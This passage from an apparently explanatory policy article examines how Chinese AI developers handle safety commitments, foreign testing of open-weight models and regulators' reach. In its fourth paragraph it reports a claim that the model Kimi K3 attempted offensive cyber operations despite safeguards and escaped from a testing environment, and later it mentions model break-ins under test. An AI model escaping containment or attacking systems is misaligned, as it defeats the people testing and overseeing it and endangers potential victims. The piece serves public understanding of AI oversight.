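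This is bad news for countries that are counting on free Chinese models in case the United States cuts off access to its own. It could be useful for safety, because a government that registers models before open release can also ask what tests the developer has run. But Beijing designed the controls to keep technology from rivals, and no public evidence suggests that it considers a model's danger to people in other countries in its decisions.

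### Promises and tests

The Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI later joined Zhipu in signing the Seoul commitments. In 2025 METR counted 12 companies that had published the kind of safety framework signatories had promised, and none was Chinese. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed similar domestic commitments, which covered testing and security but set no level of risk at which a company would stop.

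Some Chinese developers have gone further in other ways. DeepSeek published its R1 research in *Nature* in September 2025 and added information on the model's safety during peer review. The next month, Zhipu's chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it can be done safely and the public supports it. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) found no signature from the leadership of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Zhang's signature does not bind his company, but it suggests that at least one Chinese executive is concerned about the gravest risks.

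Foreign institutes have tested Chinese models, apparently without special help from the developers. In 2025 CAISI ran DeepSeek's published weights on its own servers. In July 2026 Britain's AISI and CAISI examined Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot published on 27 July, according to HaystackID's *DoorDash AI inquiry turns model selection into a governance test*. The American congressman Ro Khanna (2026) told the Commerce Department in a letter that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, and that it escaped from a testing environment in August.

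With public weights, testers can take as long as they like, remove the safeguards and publish a harsh report without losing access, which an agreement with the developer may not allow. But they usually start after the model is available to criminals, and they learn nothing about how the developer uses its models internally. No public record shows a foreign institute testing a Chinese model before release with its developer's cooperation.

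A developer that plans to publish a model's weights could limit what the model can do by leaving material on cyberattacks out of its training data. This suits open weights better than training the model to refuse, because users can train away a refusal more easily than they can teach the model a skill it lacks. Foreign governments could ask Moonshot or DeepSeek to do this, then test the published model themselves.

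### How different are they from American companies?

DeepSeek is unusually hard for foreign regulators to reach. It told AGCM that it had no offices outside China, so a foreign regulator has few staff to question and few assets to seize. European regulators can hold a Chinese company with a large business in Europe to their rules, much as they can Google. Alibaba has data centres in Europe and across Asia, and its shopping site AliExpress accepted binding commitments under the EU's law on online platforms in 2025. The Irish regulator fined ByteDance's TikTok €530 million that year for transferring Europeans' data to China. Zhipu has sought government customers in Southeast Asia and the Middle East, and those governments could ask for safety tests in their contracts.

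Open weights set Chinese developers apart in practice, but a developer can stop releasing them. Alibaba has kept several of its strongest Qwen models closed, and a customer abroad who uses one online depends on Alibaba much as a ChatGPT customer depends on OpenAI. Meta has also released open weights, which are just as hard to recall as Chinese ones.

Other apparent differences may only reflect a lack of evidence. Nearly everything known about how Chinese developers respond to foreign demands comes from one company and concerns privacy or consumer warnings. AISI has no testing agreement with a Chinese developer, but this doesn't show that Moonshot or Zhipu refused one, because neither side has said whether Britain asked. American companies disclosed most of the known break-ins by models under test, so the few known Chinese incidents may mean that Chinese laboratories have had fewer or only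 that they have reported fewer. Singapore, which has a safety institute and good relations with Beijing, could get some of the missing evidence by asking Alibaba or Zhipu for a few weeks' access to a model before its release.
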